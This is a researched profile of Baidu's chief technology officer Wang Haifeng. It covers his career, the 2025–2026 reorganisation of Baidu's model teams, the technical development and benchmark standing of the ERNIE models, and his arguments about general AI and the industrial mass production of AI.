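# Wang Haifeng of Baidu on developing and governing large models

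## Who is Wang Haifeng, and does he still run Baidu's large models?

Wang Haifeng (王海峰) is a Chinese computer scientist and the chief technology officer of Baidu, the Beijing company behind China's most-used search engine. He led the team that built ERNIE Bot (文心一言), one of the first ChatGPT-style chatbots from a large Chinese company, which Baidu presented in March 2023. His opinions on large models are of interest mainly because he spent several years talking about how such systems should be built, used and controlled while he was in charge of building one. Since November 2025, the departments that develop Baidu's models have reported to the chief executive, Robin Li (李彦宏). Wang seems to have kept his titles but no longer runs the models.

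Several terms recur in his speeches. A large model (大模型) is a neural network with billions of parameters or more, trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. ERNIE (文心) is Baidu's family of large models, which began in 2019 as a language-understanding model. ERNIE Bot is the chatbot built on it. Baidu later renamed the chatbot 文小言, and in June 2026 it merged the web version into another of its assistants, according to *转向B端、启用孙天祥，百度AI还剩几张底牌？* (任, 2026), an article for the technology outlet Tech星球. PaddlePaddle (飞桨) is Baidu's open-source deep-learning framework, which its engineers use to build, train and run their models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting missing text or the text that comes next.

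Chinese uses the word 安全 for both "safety" and "security". In Chinese policy it covers content control, data protection and system failures as well as risks from advanced AI. When Wang calls for 安全, he may not mean what a Western alignment researcher means by "safety", and often only the context shows which meaning he intends.

### From machine translation to chief technology officer

Wang earned his bachelor's (1993), master's (1996) and doctorate (1999) in computer science at Harbin Institute of Technology, in north-eastern China. The university's page on him, *王海峰* (2024), gives these years and the dates of his early jobs. He was an associate researcher at Microsoft Research China from March 1999 to June 2000, then a research scientist at iSilk.com until February 2002. He next spent almost eight years at Toshiba's research centre in China, where he was chief research scientist and deputy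 director.

He worked on machine translation, and much of his research dealt with a shortage of data. Translation systems of that period learned from texts available in two languages, and many language pairs had very few. In a 2007 paper, Wang and his regular co-author Wu Hua addressed this by using a third, "pivot" language. If two languages share almost no translated text but each shares plenty with English, the system learns which phrases correspond between the first language and English, and between English and the second. It then multiplies the probabilities along each path to estimate a direct translation. Another paper from that year used an older, rule-based translator to generate what people would now call synthetic data for training a statistical one.

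Wang joined Baidu in January 2010. He set up several departments there, including those for natural language processing and internet data, according to a company statement cited by Liao (2019) in *Baidu Names AI Chief Wang Haifeng as New CTO*. Baidu's official biography, *Haifeng Wang*, lists most of his later roles. He became a vice president in 2013, oversaw the core search products from 2014 to 2017, became a senior vice president in 2018, and has been chief technology officer since May 2019.

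That biography omits two steps that matter for the large models. Wang put together Baidu's AI platform group (AIG) in 2017 and also took charge of its basic-technology group (TG) at the end of 2018, according to 王 (2026) in *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场*, an analysis for the business outlet EqualOcean (亿欧). Ye and Teng (2019), in *Baidu Names New Tech Chief After Nine Years Without CTO*, don't confirm those dates, but they described Wang as director of both groups in May 2019 and wrote that he would keep both posts. Accounts of a 2018 "merger" are therefore a little loose, since the two groups had one head but still went by separate names.

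Wang also held posts in the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's learned society. He was its first president from China, according to both Liao and Harbin Institute of Technology's alumni page, *Famous Alumni* (2022). Baidu calls him a former president but gives no date. The only explicit date, 2013, comes from a company directory, The Org's *Haifeng Wang*, which is a weak source. It is very likely right, though, because the Harbin page's outdated job titles include both ACL president and Baidu vice president, the rank he reached in 2013. When the ACL founded an Asia-Pacific chapter at its 2018 meeting in Melbourne, it made Wang the first chair, according to Synced's *Tag* page on him.

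Robin Li announced Wang's promotion to chief technology officer on 31 May 2019. The post had been empty for nine years, since a wave of departures among senior managers. Two weeks before the announcement, the head of the search business had resigned, just after Baidu reported a net loss of 327 million yuan for the first quarter, its first quarterly loss since it listed in 2005. In the press release, which Liao quoted, Li said that innovation, above all technical innovation, was the only way to cope. Wang was therefore promoted as part of a technical remedy for a commercial problem, which is relevant to the complaints of 2026. Wang has also taken on public roles outside the company, as director of a national engineering centre for deep learning and as a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

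### Who has controlled the models since November 2025

On 25 November 2025 Baidu announced two new departments for large models. The Foundation Model R&D Department (BMU), headed by Wu Tian (吴甜), would build general-purpose models. The Applied Model R&D Department (AMU), headed by Jia Lei (贾磊), Baidu's chief architect for speech, would tune and explore specialised models for particular business uses. Both would report directly to Li. Baidu also said that Wang would remain chief technology officer, chair of the Technical Strategy Committee and head of Baidu Research, according to Pandaily's *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025), which gives Baidu as its source. The departments came out of the company's shared technology group, TPG, which Baidu split in two, according to 任.

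At the time, Baidu had just had another loss-making quarter and was carrying out its largest round of layoffs in recent years, according to TrendForce's *Baidu Reportedly Launches Its Biggest Layoffs in Years* (2025), which cited the South China Morning Post. The first appointments still hardly broke with Wang's era. Wu had risen through the organisation Wang built. She joined Baidu in 2006, moved to the newly formed natural language processing department in 2010, became executive director of AIG in 2018, and later ran PaddlePaddle and much of the company's other AI work, according to the career summary in 快科技's *入职20年 百度集团副总裁吴甜离职 97后接棒* (2026). In November 2025, she began reporting to a different person.

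In May 2026, Baidu went further and set up a model committee, the BMC, to coordinate work from the choice of technical direction to training and use in products. CnTechPost's *Baidu steps up AI offensive with new model committee* (2026) took this from the Chinese outlet China Star Market, which cited people familiar with the matter. CnTechPost describes the two departments as parts of the committee, while EqualOcean's 王 places the committee above them and adds that it, too, reports to Li. The members are supposed to be young researchers with a deep understanding of large models. None of these reports names Wang as a member or explains how the committee's "technology planning" fits with the Technical Strategy Committee that he chairs.

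The foundation-model department then got a new head, Sun Tianxiang (孙天祥), born in 1997, who joined Baidu around the start of July 2026 and took a seat on the model committee. As a doctoral student at Fudan University in Shanghai, he had led the development of MOSS, an open-source model in the style of ChatGPT, and he had since founded a start-up. 雷峰网's *百度基础模型换将，这一次把牌交给年轻人*, a July 2026 article in a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Baidu had also talked to Lin Junyang, the former technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, before choosing Sun. It contrasts Sun with the previous generation of Baidu's AI leaders, who came to large models from search, language processing and knowledge graphs. The article does not name Wang in that passage, but the description fits him closely.

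Sources disagree about when Wu gave up the department. EqualOcean's 王 writes that Sun replaced her in July. Two reports from 29 October 2026 date her exit to May, after which she became deputy head of Baidu Research, the institute that Wang heads. These are the 快科技 piece and 可 (2026), *吴甜已离职，百度基础模型进展持续推进*, for National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). They appeared about an hour apart and use nearly the same words, so they probably count as one source. The versions can both be true if Wu stepped down in May, when the committee began its work, and the department had no announced head until Sun arrived. May looks like the better date for her exit and July for his start. On 29 October a Baidu public-relations manager confirmed that Wu had left the company.

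EqualOcean's 王, writing in August 2026, interprets these events as Li taking back command of the models step by step. On this account, Wang kept the three posts that Baidu had listed in November, but his responsibilities shrank. 王 suggests Li acted because he was dissatisfied that years of heavy research spending had not produced enough revenue, and because Wang was better at the technology than at making money from it.

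The new reporting lines are well supported, since they come from Baidu's own announcement. The evidence for the motive is much weaker. It consists of the outlet's inference and the account of an unnamed person close to Baidu, who told EqualOcean that the company puts too much weight on technology and is too slow to commercialise it. Some of the article's own figures are also evidence against that motive. Baidu's AI businesses brought in about 40 billion yuan in 2025, and the article attributes the company's flat total revenue to shrinking advertising, over which a technology chief has limited influence. As evidence that ERNIE has faded with the public, the article cites its absence from the ten most-used AI apps in June 2026, but that ranking covers only standalone apps. 任 gives under 5 million monthly users for the standalone ERNIE app, but 360 million in the first quarter for the assistant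 inside Baidu's main search app.

Baidu's own account of these events mentions no demotion. In November 2025 it presented the changes as a way to raise model development to the highest level of the company and move towards younger leaders. A promotional text from July 2026, which the business site Caijing carried as 财经网's *百度持续加码AI技术投入* (2026), presents the committee and Sun's arrival as parts of a deliberate talent plan. It cites the popularity of a new Baidu model that reads text from document images as "direct" proof that the plan works. This is weak evidence, because such a model is far from being a general foundation model and Baidu had released it before announcing Sun's appointment.

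Li gave his reasons for centralising at the company's annual conference on 12 November 2026, in a talk about mistakes Baidu had made with AI. Early on, its engineers were keen to fine-tune open-source models for their own products, and the results were good until the underlying models advanced, according to 第一财经's *李彦宏：AI变革时代百度踩过这些坑* (2026), a report by the business outlet Yicai. In a second Yicai report, 第一财经's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑 组织效率与资源分散挑战* (2026), Li explains that Baidu at first let each business department train its own models and later handed the work to a dedicated team, which was more efficient and scattered resources less. This is a sensible argument for having one team, but it has no bearing on who should lead it. The report also gives no date for the change, so it may not refer to the November 2025 reorganisation.

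It is also unclear whether the new arrangement has produced better models. Users liked ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu formally released in January 2026, but many complained about version 5.1, which followed in May. A former member of the model team told 任 that the trouble came from a steady loss of core staff and from constant reorganisation, which meant the teams were always adjusting to one another, but this is the account of a single anonymous source. Version 5.1 came out half a year after the models passed to Li, so its reception is hard to blame on Wang alone.

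EqualOcean's August article is the most recent published account of which positions Wang holds. Baidu's later announcements feature other people, such as Li, who was the named speaker when the company presented its latest ERNIE models on 12 November (Baidu, 2026). As of early December 2026, Wang is therefore probably still chief technology officer, chair of the Technical Strategy Committee and head of Baidu Research, though no statement from that month confirms it. He was responsible for ERNIE when he spoke about it before November 2025, but the model departments have reported to someone else since then, so he would have made any later statements as a senior technologist who no longer ran them.

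## How did his teams build ERNIE, and how good is it?

ERNIE began as a Chinese answer to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in blanks. During pretraining, software hides a random share of the words in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible missing word, and training adjusts the parameters so that the right words become more probable. In Chinese text the software hides single characters. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, kept this method but changed what the software hides. (The Wang here is Shuohuan Wang, another Baidu researcher.)

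Their example is a sentence that describes Harry Potter as "a series of fantasy novels" and names J. K. Rowling as the writer. If the software hides only "Harry", the neighbouring "Potter" nearly reveals the answer, and the model can ignore the rest of the sentence. The problem is worse in Chinese, where hiding one character of 哈利·波特 leaves three others visible. ERNIE's training therefore also hides whole names and whole phrases such as "a series of". When all of "J. K. Rowling" is hidden, the model can only recover the name by connecting it with Harry Potter, which comes close to storing the fact that she wrote the books. The model does not consult a database of facts. Language tools mark the names and phrases in the training text, and training progresses from hiding single characters to hiding phrases and then names.

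### The early papers and their results

The first ERNIE was the same size as the smaller version of BERT and scored higher on all five Chinese tasks in the paper. The F1 score in the table penalises both missed and false answers.

| Task (test set) | BERT | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (XNLI, accuracy) | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (LCQMC, accuracy) | 87.0 | 87.4 |
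| Finding names in text (MSRA-NER, F1) | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Positive or negative review? (ChnSentiCorp, accuracy) | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| Picking the right answer to a question (NLPCC-DBQA, F1) | 80.8 | 82.7 |

Sun and colleagues credit these gains to the knowledge that the masking adds, but their follow-up tests suggest that the training data mattered at least as much. On a tenth of the data, hiding phrases and names as well as characters raised XNLI accuracy from 76.8 to 77.6 percent. Using all the data added another 0.8 points. Adding forum conversations to the encyclopedia and news text, with an extra task of telling real exchanges from fake ones, raised accuracy by a full point. The paper also shows six fill-in-the-blank questions. BERT got none right and ERNIE got five, missing only the capital of Australia, which it gave as Melbourne. The questions illustrate the idea well but are weak evidence,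 because the team picked them.

The first ERNIE also looked weaker once Baidu tested it more widely. Three months later, in *ERNIE 2.0*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared it with BERT on nine Chinese tasks, and it did worse on all three that involved reading a passage and answering questions about it. They attributed this to its shorter training texts, which had at most 128 tokens (the small units into which a model splits text), compared with up to 512 for BERT.

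ERNIE 2.0 fixed this and added more training tasks, introduced one after another. Besides restoring hidden names, its tasks included putting shuffled passages back in order and judging from search-engine logs whether a page title suited a query. A model that trains on one new task at a time tends to lose what it learned from earlier ones, while training on everything at once requires every task to be ready at the start. ERNIE 2.0 starts each stage from the existing parameters and trains the new task together with the old ones. In a small trial with four tasks, training them one at a time gave 77.3 percent on an English inference test, training them all at once gave 78.7, and the new method gave 79.0. Most of the benefit therefore came from continuing to train on the old tasks, and the staged schedule added little. On GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, the large ERNIE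 2.0 scored 83.6 against 80.5 for the large BERT.

Two years later, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) scaled the approach up to 10 billion parameters in *ERNIE 3.0* and added explicit facts from a knowledge graph, which stores more than 50 million facts as triples such as (Harry Potter, author, J. K. Rowling). In training, they paired a triple with an encyclopedia sentence that mentions both names, then hid either the relation or some words of the sentence. The model has to infer a hidden relation, such as "author", from the sentence, and it can use the triple to restore hidden words. The graph was still a tiny part of the training material, at 0.7 billion tokens against 314.7 billion of web text, although the team repeated it ten times.

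ERNIE 3.0 also combined understanding and generation, which earlier models had usually kept separate. A large shared network of 48 layers feeds two small branches of 12 layers each. The branch for understanding uses the text on both sides of a blank, while the branch for generation uses only the preceding text, as it must to write new text.

Sun and colleagues reported that their model beat all earlier models on 54 Chinese tasks. The English version took first place on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, on 3 July 2021, scoring 90.6 percent against 89.8 for humans. The gains varied widely. Accuracy at identifying the noun a pronoun refers to rose from 69.7 to 95.4 percent, but on XNLI the new model beat the previous best by only 0.7 points. Without training on the specific task, it scored 44.3 percent on a Chinese inference test with three possible answers, about the same as a rival model.

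These results come from models that engineers mostly adapted to one narrow task at a time, and a high SuperGLUE score in 2021 is weak evidence of how well a chatbot answers questions in 2026. But they do show that Baidu had a serious research programme in language models well before ChatGPT. That programme also produced a much larger version called ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

Wang Haifeng's own role is less clear. The first ERNIE paper lists ten authors, and he is not one of them. The last is Wu Hua, his regular co-author from the translation years. The ERNIE 2.0 paper lists him last of seven authors, and the ERNIE 3.0 paper last of 22. In this field the last author is usually the head of the group, so the author lists suggest that he supervised the work more than he did it himself.

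### What Wang named at the launch of ERNIE Bot

Li and Wang presented ERNIE Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023. Wang explained the technology, naming six techniques: supervised fine-tuning, learning from human feedback, prompts, knowledge enhancement, retrieval augmentation and dialogue augmentation. Following one question, such as "Who wrote Harry Potter?", is the easiest way to see what each does.

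A model fresh from pretraining might respond to a quiz question with another one, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer by training it on examples of questions with good answers. In learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same question, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This mostly affects how helpful, polite and cautious an answer is, but it can also reward an answer that merely sounds right. Prompts, the instructions and examples placed around the user's question, can change an answer's form or length without changing the model's parameters.

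Most chatbots of the time used those methods in some form. Baidu had a longer history with the other techniques. Knowledge enhancement (知识增强) is its name for using facts about entities and their relations in training or answering, which should make the model more likely to name the right author. With retrieval augmentation (检索增强), the system fetches documents for the question and gives them to the model before it answers. This helps most with recent events, such as the release date of a new adaptation, and it suits a company that owns a search engine. The answer can still be wrong if the documents are wrong or the model misreads them. Dialogue augmentation lets the system carry information from one turn to the next, so that it can answer a follow-up like "When was she born?" with Rowling's birthday.

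Baidu does not seem to have published experiments that separate the effects of these six techniques in ERNIE Bot, so it is hard to tell how much knowledge enhancement, the idea most closely tied to ERNIE's history, contributed to the product.

Wang kept presenting new versions for two and a half years. He explained ERNIE 3.5 in the summer of 2023 and the technology behind 4.0 that October, when Li gave the main launch speech. He introduced 4.0 Turbo, a faster version, in June 2024 and X1.1 in September 2025. X1.1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Li presented the preview of ERNIE 5.0 on 13 November 2025, twelve days before the model departments began reporting to him.

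### How the recent models work

Baidu has published much more about the design of ERNIE 4.5, which it launched in March 2025. That summer it released the weights of ten models in the series, ranging from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters, as TechNode (2025) reported. The larger ones use a mixture of experts. Many of their layers contain a set of smaller networks, the "experts", and a router chooses a few of them for each token. This keeps the computation per token modest even when the model is very large. In the largest ERNIE 4.5 model, 47 billion of the 424 billion parameters are active for each token.

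Text and images share part of this network and have separate experts for the rest. The model card, Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 VL 424B A47B Base PT*, lists 64 experts for text and 64 for vision, with eight of each kind active. The separation is meant to keep training on images from damaging the model's language ability, and vice versa. For the same reason, the team trained the text parameters first and added the image components later.

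In *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, Baidu's ERNIE Team (2026) gave up this separation. ERNIE 5.0 has about a trillion parameters, with under 3 percent active for each token, and it trains on text, images, video and audio together from the start. All four share one pool of experts, and the router assigns tokens to experts without a label for their medium. The model can also produce all four. It generates text token by token and images from coarse to fine. For video, it also predicts the next frame.

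The experts specialised anyway. The experts used most for understanding images were largely the same as those used most for understanding video, but few of them were also among those used most for generating images. The router seems to have sorted tokens more by task than by medium, which is a fairly good argument for letting it learn how to divide them.

One training method, elastic training, produces smaller models in the same run as the large one. For some training examples, the software uses fewer of the network's layers or experts, so that the remaining parts learn to work without the rest. The team cut an experimental version of ERNIE 5.0 down to 35.8 percent of its total parameters and 53.7 percent of its active ones. After the same later training, the smaller model averaged 75.17 on a set of tests, compared with 75.55 for the full one.

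The other method is for problems so hard that the model never solves them. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to correct answers, so it can't teach the model anything if every attempt fails. The team therefore shows the model the beginning of a worked solution and reveals less of it over time. The fraction revealed is p × exp(−γ × t × s), where p is the starting fraction, γ sets how fast it declines, t counts the training steps and s is the model's initial success rate on that problem. Hints for easier problems fade faster. But if s is zero, the formula as printed never reduces the hint, although the stated aim is for the model to end up working alone.

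Wang comes first in the list of contributors to ERNIE 5.0, ahead of Wu Hua and Wu Tian. The report is dated February 2026, after the reorganisation, but the preview came out before the reorganisation, so most of the work must have happened while he was in charge.

His teams' work probably carried over into ERNIE 5.1 too. According to *Baidu ERNIE 5.1*, a post on Codersera's company blog, Baidu announced the model on 8 May 2026, with about a third of 5.0's total parameters and half its active parameters. Those proportions are very close to those in the elastic-training experiment. If Baidu did cut 5.1 out of 5.0, that would explain much of the 94 percent saving in pretraining cost reported in a headline by The Decoder, a technology news site, because most of the training would already have been done for 5.0.

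ERNIE 5.5 is a newer design from after Wang's time. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), published on 5 November, describes a language model with 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, that Baidu pretrained from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens. Much of the design is meant to make long texts more efficient to process. Only one layer in seven keeps access to every earlier token, and the others compress each block of 128 tokens into a single entry while keeping a short stretch of recent text in full. Several routers jointly choose the experts because Baidu found that a single router's scores were a poor guide to which experts were useful.

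ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, the first version of 5.5 to be trained further after pretraining, followed on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). Li presented for Baidu the next day.

### Baidu's scores and other people's

According to Baidu's published scores, ERNIE 5.0 was very good at recalling facts and following instructions, and weaker at hard reasoning. The figures below are a selection from the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*. Baidu ran the tests with its own evaluation software.

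| Test | ERNIE 5.0 | GPT-5 (High) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 74.0 | 51.3 | 69.3 |
| Instructions over several turns (MultiChallenge) | 66.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 86.4 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 25.8 | 24.8 | 37.5 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 79.6 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
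| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 76.2 | 81.7 | 86.3 |

The team concedes a "moderate gap" to models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest reasoning tests. It writes that ERNIE 5.0 matches or beats GPT-5 on most tests of general reasoning, mathematics and coding, but GPT-5 is ahead on seven of the ten tests in those areas in the team's own results. ERNIE leads on 12 of the 21 language tests overall only because it does so well on facts, following instructions and using tools.

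Independent test results are less complete. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured the 5.0 preview, and LLMBase's *baidu Models* reproduces its scores. The preview scored 77.7 percent on GPQA and 12.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, well below what Baidu later reported for the finished model, but its 81.2 on LiveCodeBench is higher than Baidu's figure. These gaps don't show that Baidu inflated its results, because the preview and the finished model differ and the test settings may differ too. In May 2026, when the preview was half a year old, it ranked 105th of 365 models on the tester's overall index, according to another third-party copy, Design for Online's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*. Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* now gives no score on the current index and notes that the model has no public API, the interface through which outsiders could test it.

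ERNIE 5.1 looks better on the Text Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Its preview came 13th with 1,476 points, according to The Decoder. The leader, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, had 1,503. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the leader's answer about 54 percent of the time. This small gap fits Baidu's claim that 5.1 came close to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Baidu also claimed that 5.1 beat the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on some agent tasks, which require a model to plan steps and use tools, but votes on chat answers don't measure performance on such tasks.

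Tech星球 reported many user complaints after the release of 5.1, which are harder to reconcile with the ranking. The difference may be partly because leaderboard voters judged short exchanges with a preview, while customers used the finished product for their own work. Complaints are also a biased sample, since satisfied users have less reason to post.

In August 2026, Baidu's management said that ERNIE "will return to the top tier" of the industry, according to TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026). This amounts to admitting that ERNIE had dropped out of the top tier. The evidence puts ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 among the strong models of their time but behind the best, with difficult reasoning as their clearest weakness.

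ERNIE 5.5 should be easier to judge, because anyone with enough hardware can now test Flash Preview without waiting for access from Baidu. Baidu released the model's weights on 24 November, as TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reported.

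## Why does he think large models lead to general AI and to mass production?

Since 2023, Wang has repeatedly claimed that large models bring general AI (通用人工智能, usually "AGI" in English) closer and that they let companies produce AI in roughly the way factories produce goods. Both claims are about large models as a class, so they don't depend on ERNIE being the best one.

### From broad models to general AI

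Wang argued that large models lead to general AI in a keynote on 14 June 2024 at the Beijing Zhiyuan Conference, the yearly meeting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The English account, Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Large Models Signal the Dawn of General AI*, comes from Baidu's own events team. Wang considered how widely the technology applies and how complete its abilities are.

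He explained the link to general AI with a short history of the field. Early AI systems followed rules that people wrote by hand, and statistical systems later learned from data. Deep learning then made it possible to use one kind of network for many problems, and large models made it possible to use the same trained model. A single model can now split Chinese text into words, parse sentences, translate, answer questions and hold a conversation, tasks that used to require separate systems. It also works across human languages, formal languages such as computer code, and other kinds of data such as images.

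Wang links large models to general AI through four basic abilities: understanding, generation, logic ("reasoning" in the English account) and memory. At a conference at Tsinghua University in September 2023, he explained how other abilities draw on these four. To solve an exam problem, a model has to understand the question, remember the relevant facts, work out the answer by logic and generate the text of a solution. Writing, programming and planning also depend on the four, in different proportions. According to 环球网's *百度CTO王海峰:知识增强大语言模型具备人工智能的四项基础能力* (2023), he holds that a system gets closer to general AI as the four get stronger, and he sees the "dawn" (曙光) of general AI in large language models because they have all four.

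Specialists in language processing had not had anything with this breadth before. But to get from breadth to general intelligence, Wang relies on the premise that these four abilities are the foundation of all the others, which he states but doesn't defend. If general intelligence also requires something else, such as learning lasting lessons from experience, a model could improve at all four and still fall short. His list of abilities has also varied. In a talk in Zhuhai in spring 2023, he spoke of models that understand, have logic, reason, create and have emotions, according to 环球网's *百度CTO王海峰:文心一言落地水到渠成,带来三大产业机会*. He didn't include memory then, and he has since dropped emotion.

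It is also unclear how to measure the four abilities. In November 2023, Wang told reporters that ERNIE 4.0's logic had improved nearly three times as much as its understanding, and its memory more than twice as much (刘 and 李, 2023, *百度CTO王海峰:大模型加速产业智能化*). He named no test or unit, so nobody outside Baidu can check these figures.

According to the Tsinghua speech, a model trained only on Chinese was better at generation than a multilingual model with the same amount of training data and number of parameters, but worse at understanding and logic. This suggests that what a model learns from other languages helps it reason in Chinese, which is the kind of transfer Wang's argument needs. It also suggests that one of the four abilities can improve while another gets worse. If so, "closer to general AI" has no clear meaning until someone decides how much each ability counts.

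Wang doesn't define general AI in these speeches or give a date for it. The closest he comes to a timetable is his forecast at the Zhiyuan conference that the scaling law would hold for several more years. The scaling law is the observation that a model's prediction error falls fairly predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. He repeated the forecast that October, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *Insights from Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng*. The forecast is about continued improvement, and it is compatible with general AI arriving at almost any time or never.

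In Wang's view, agents let a model act as well as talk. Baidu's version in 2023 added understanding, planning, reflection and "evolution" to the basic model. By June 2024, Wang was saying that his teams had fine-tuned the model on examples of thinking a task through, used preferences to teach it which decisions are better, and applied reinforcement learning so that it would reflect on its results. One such agent turned a user's request into code and ran it. The need for so much extra training slightly weakens the idea that planning follows from the four basic abilities. Wang could reply that planning is built from those abilities and the training only teaches the model to use them.

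He also predicted that agents would mature and that many people would adopt them. Evidence from 2026 partly supports this. Office agents and similar tools in China had 21.15 million active users at the end of August, up from 6.19 million a year earlier, according to 新京报's *AI应用月报* (2026), a monthly survey by a Beijing newspaper. Baidu's agent, 百度搭子, came second with 7.88 million monthly users. But its users averaged only 2.5 minutes a month on it, compared with 20.2 minutes for users of Tencent's WorkBuddy, the market leader. Most of Baidu's users seem to have tried the agent without making it part of their work.

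### Models as factory goods

Wang made the industrial argument earlier, saying in 2019 that deep learning had the three marks of industrial mass production (工业大生产): standardisation, automation and modularity. He finds the same marks in the mechanical, electrical and information revolutions. In AI, standardisation means that one framework works with many models and many kinds of chip. Automation means that software does much of the work of training, adapting and deploying a model. Modularity means that a developer who needs a particular function can pick a finished model from a library. In September 2023 he said that four years of development had confirmed this view and that AI had entered the stage of mass production.

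Large models strengthen the argument because much more of the work can be shared. Suppose it costs F to build a base model and a to adapt it to one company's needs. A hundred companies working alone would spend 100 × (F + a). If they share one base, they spend F + 100 × a. Since F is far larger than a, sharing saves them nearly all of the cost. Wang compares the arrangement to a chip foundry, which makes chips for companies that have no chip plant. A few firms with the algorithms, computing power and data would produce models, and everyone else would use them through a simple platform. His slogan is "intensive production, platform-based application" (集约化生产，平台化应用).

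The comparison favors Baidu, which would be one of the foundries. Robin Li made the same case more bluntly at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2024. He said China's "war of a hundred models" had wasted an enormous amount of computing power and that a base model without applications was worthless, according to 周, 史 and colleagues (2024), who covered the conference for the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报.

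Li's example there was a courier company. To send a parcel, a customer normally fills in a form with names, addresses and telephone numbers. With ERNIE, the customer sends one picture or one sentence, and the model extracts the details. The average time per order fell from more than three minutes to 19 seconds. Li also said the model could handle more than 90 percent of after-sales problems.

This is a good case for adapting an existing model, because reading an address from a picture or a message takes general language ability and little knowledge of the courier business. But most of the hours saved are the customers'. Li's figures don't show whether the company gained, because they leave out how much each order costs to process and how often the model gets an address wrong.

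Baidu's efficiency figures are relevant to the automation part of Wang's thesis. He attributes the gains to developing ERNIE and PaddlePaddle together. In September 2023 he said that the models ran more than 30 times as fast as before. The figure had risen to more than 50 times by November and to about 105 times by June 2024. By then, Baidu also put effective training time at 98.8 percent, meaning that very little time was lost to faults and restarts. These are all Baidu's own measurements, though large drops in the cost of running models were common across the industry in those years.

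In practice, sharing a base has not removed the need for specialised models. By November 2023, Baidu and its partners had built more than ten models for particular industries, including energy, finance and aerospace. Adaptation is also a recurring cost, as Baidu learned from its early fine-tuning of open models. In November 2026, Baidu presented a reasoning model first designed for its own search engine, with a modified attention mechanism to make answers faster and cheaper. Li said the aim was to optimise large models for applications, according to *百度发布两款应用模型* (赵, 2026). Baidu still builds general bases, but tailoring models in this way differs from mass-producing one standard product.

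### Who uses the framework

Wang's main evidence that mass production has arrived is the number of people and organisations using Baidu's tools.

| Date | Developers | Organisations | What Baidu counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.94 million | 84,000 | PaddlePaddle |
| September 2023 | 8 million | 220,000 | PaddlePaddle |
| November 2023 | 8 million | 220,000 | PaddlePaddle and ERNIE |
| September 2025 | 23.33 million | 760,000 | PaddlePaddle and ERNIE |

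Deep News' *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng* (2025) reported that Wang announced the last of these at Baidu's own developer conference. The best clue to how Baidu counts is an old brochure, 百度's *PaddlePaddle* (2020), which describes its total as "cumulative" (累计) and notes that the data come from Baidu or its partners. A cumulative total can never fall, so someone who opened an account for a university course in 2019 and never came back probably still counts.

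The labels are also imprecise. Between September and November 2023, the description changed from PaddlePaddle's ecosystem to the combined ecosystem of PaddlePaddle and ERNIE, while the numbers stayed the same. The 23.33 million may therefore include developers who only send questions to ERNIE over the internet and have never used the PaddlePaddle framework. The figures show that Baidu's tools have reached a great many people, but not how many use PaddlePaddle in a given month, which is what matters for a claim about industrial production.

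Training workers is part of the same plan, because companies can adapt a shared model only if they employ people who know how. In 2020 Baidu set a target of training five million people in AI within five years. In 2025 it said it had reached the target early and would train another ten million over the following five years. It is unclear how much training a person needs to be included in these figures, and many of the trainees are probably also in the developer total.

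Wang also directs the national engineering research centre for deep learning, and that post gives the plan official backing. The centre began in 2017 as a national laboratory led by Baidu, with Tsinghua among its partners. Its results are hard to separate from Baidu's, since the framework and models central to this work are Baidu products.

### Users and revenue in 2026

ERNIE's public reach depends heavily on which product one counts. In November 2023, eight months after the launch, Wang said that ERNIE Bot had 70 million users, a total rather than a monthly figure. The standalone app had fewer than 5 million monthly users in June 2026, while the three leading apps had 382 million (ByteDance's Doubao), 167 million (Alibaba's Qwen) and 130 million (DeepSeek), according to figures from the market researcher QuestMobile reported in 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026).

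The assistant inside Baidu's main search app passed 200 million monthly users in December 2025, according to AlphaSense's *Baidu Inc Earnings*, and reached 360 million in the next quarter. Some of the increase may come from the Spring Festival, when Baidu promoted the assistant with cash gifts. People who happen to use the assistant while searching the web are also less committed than people who install a chatbot on purpose. The Baidu app itself lost about 104 million monthly users in a year and had 604 million in September 2026, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026).

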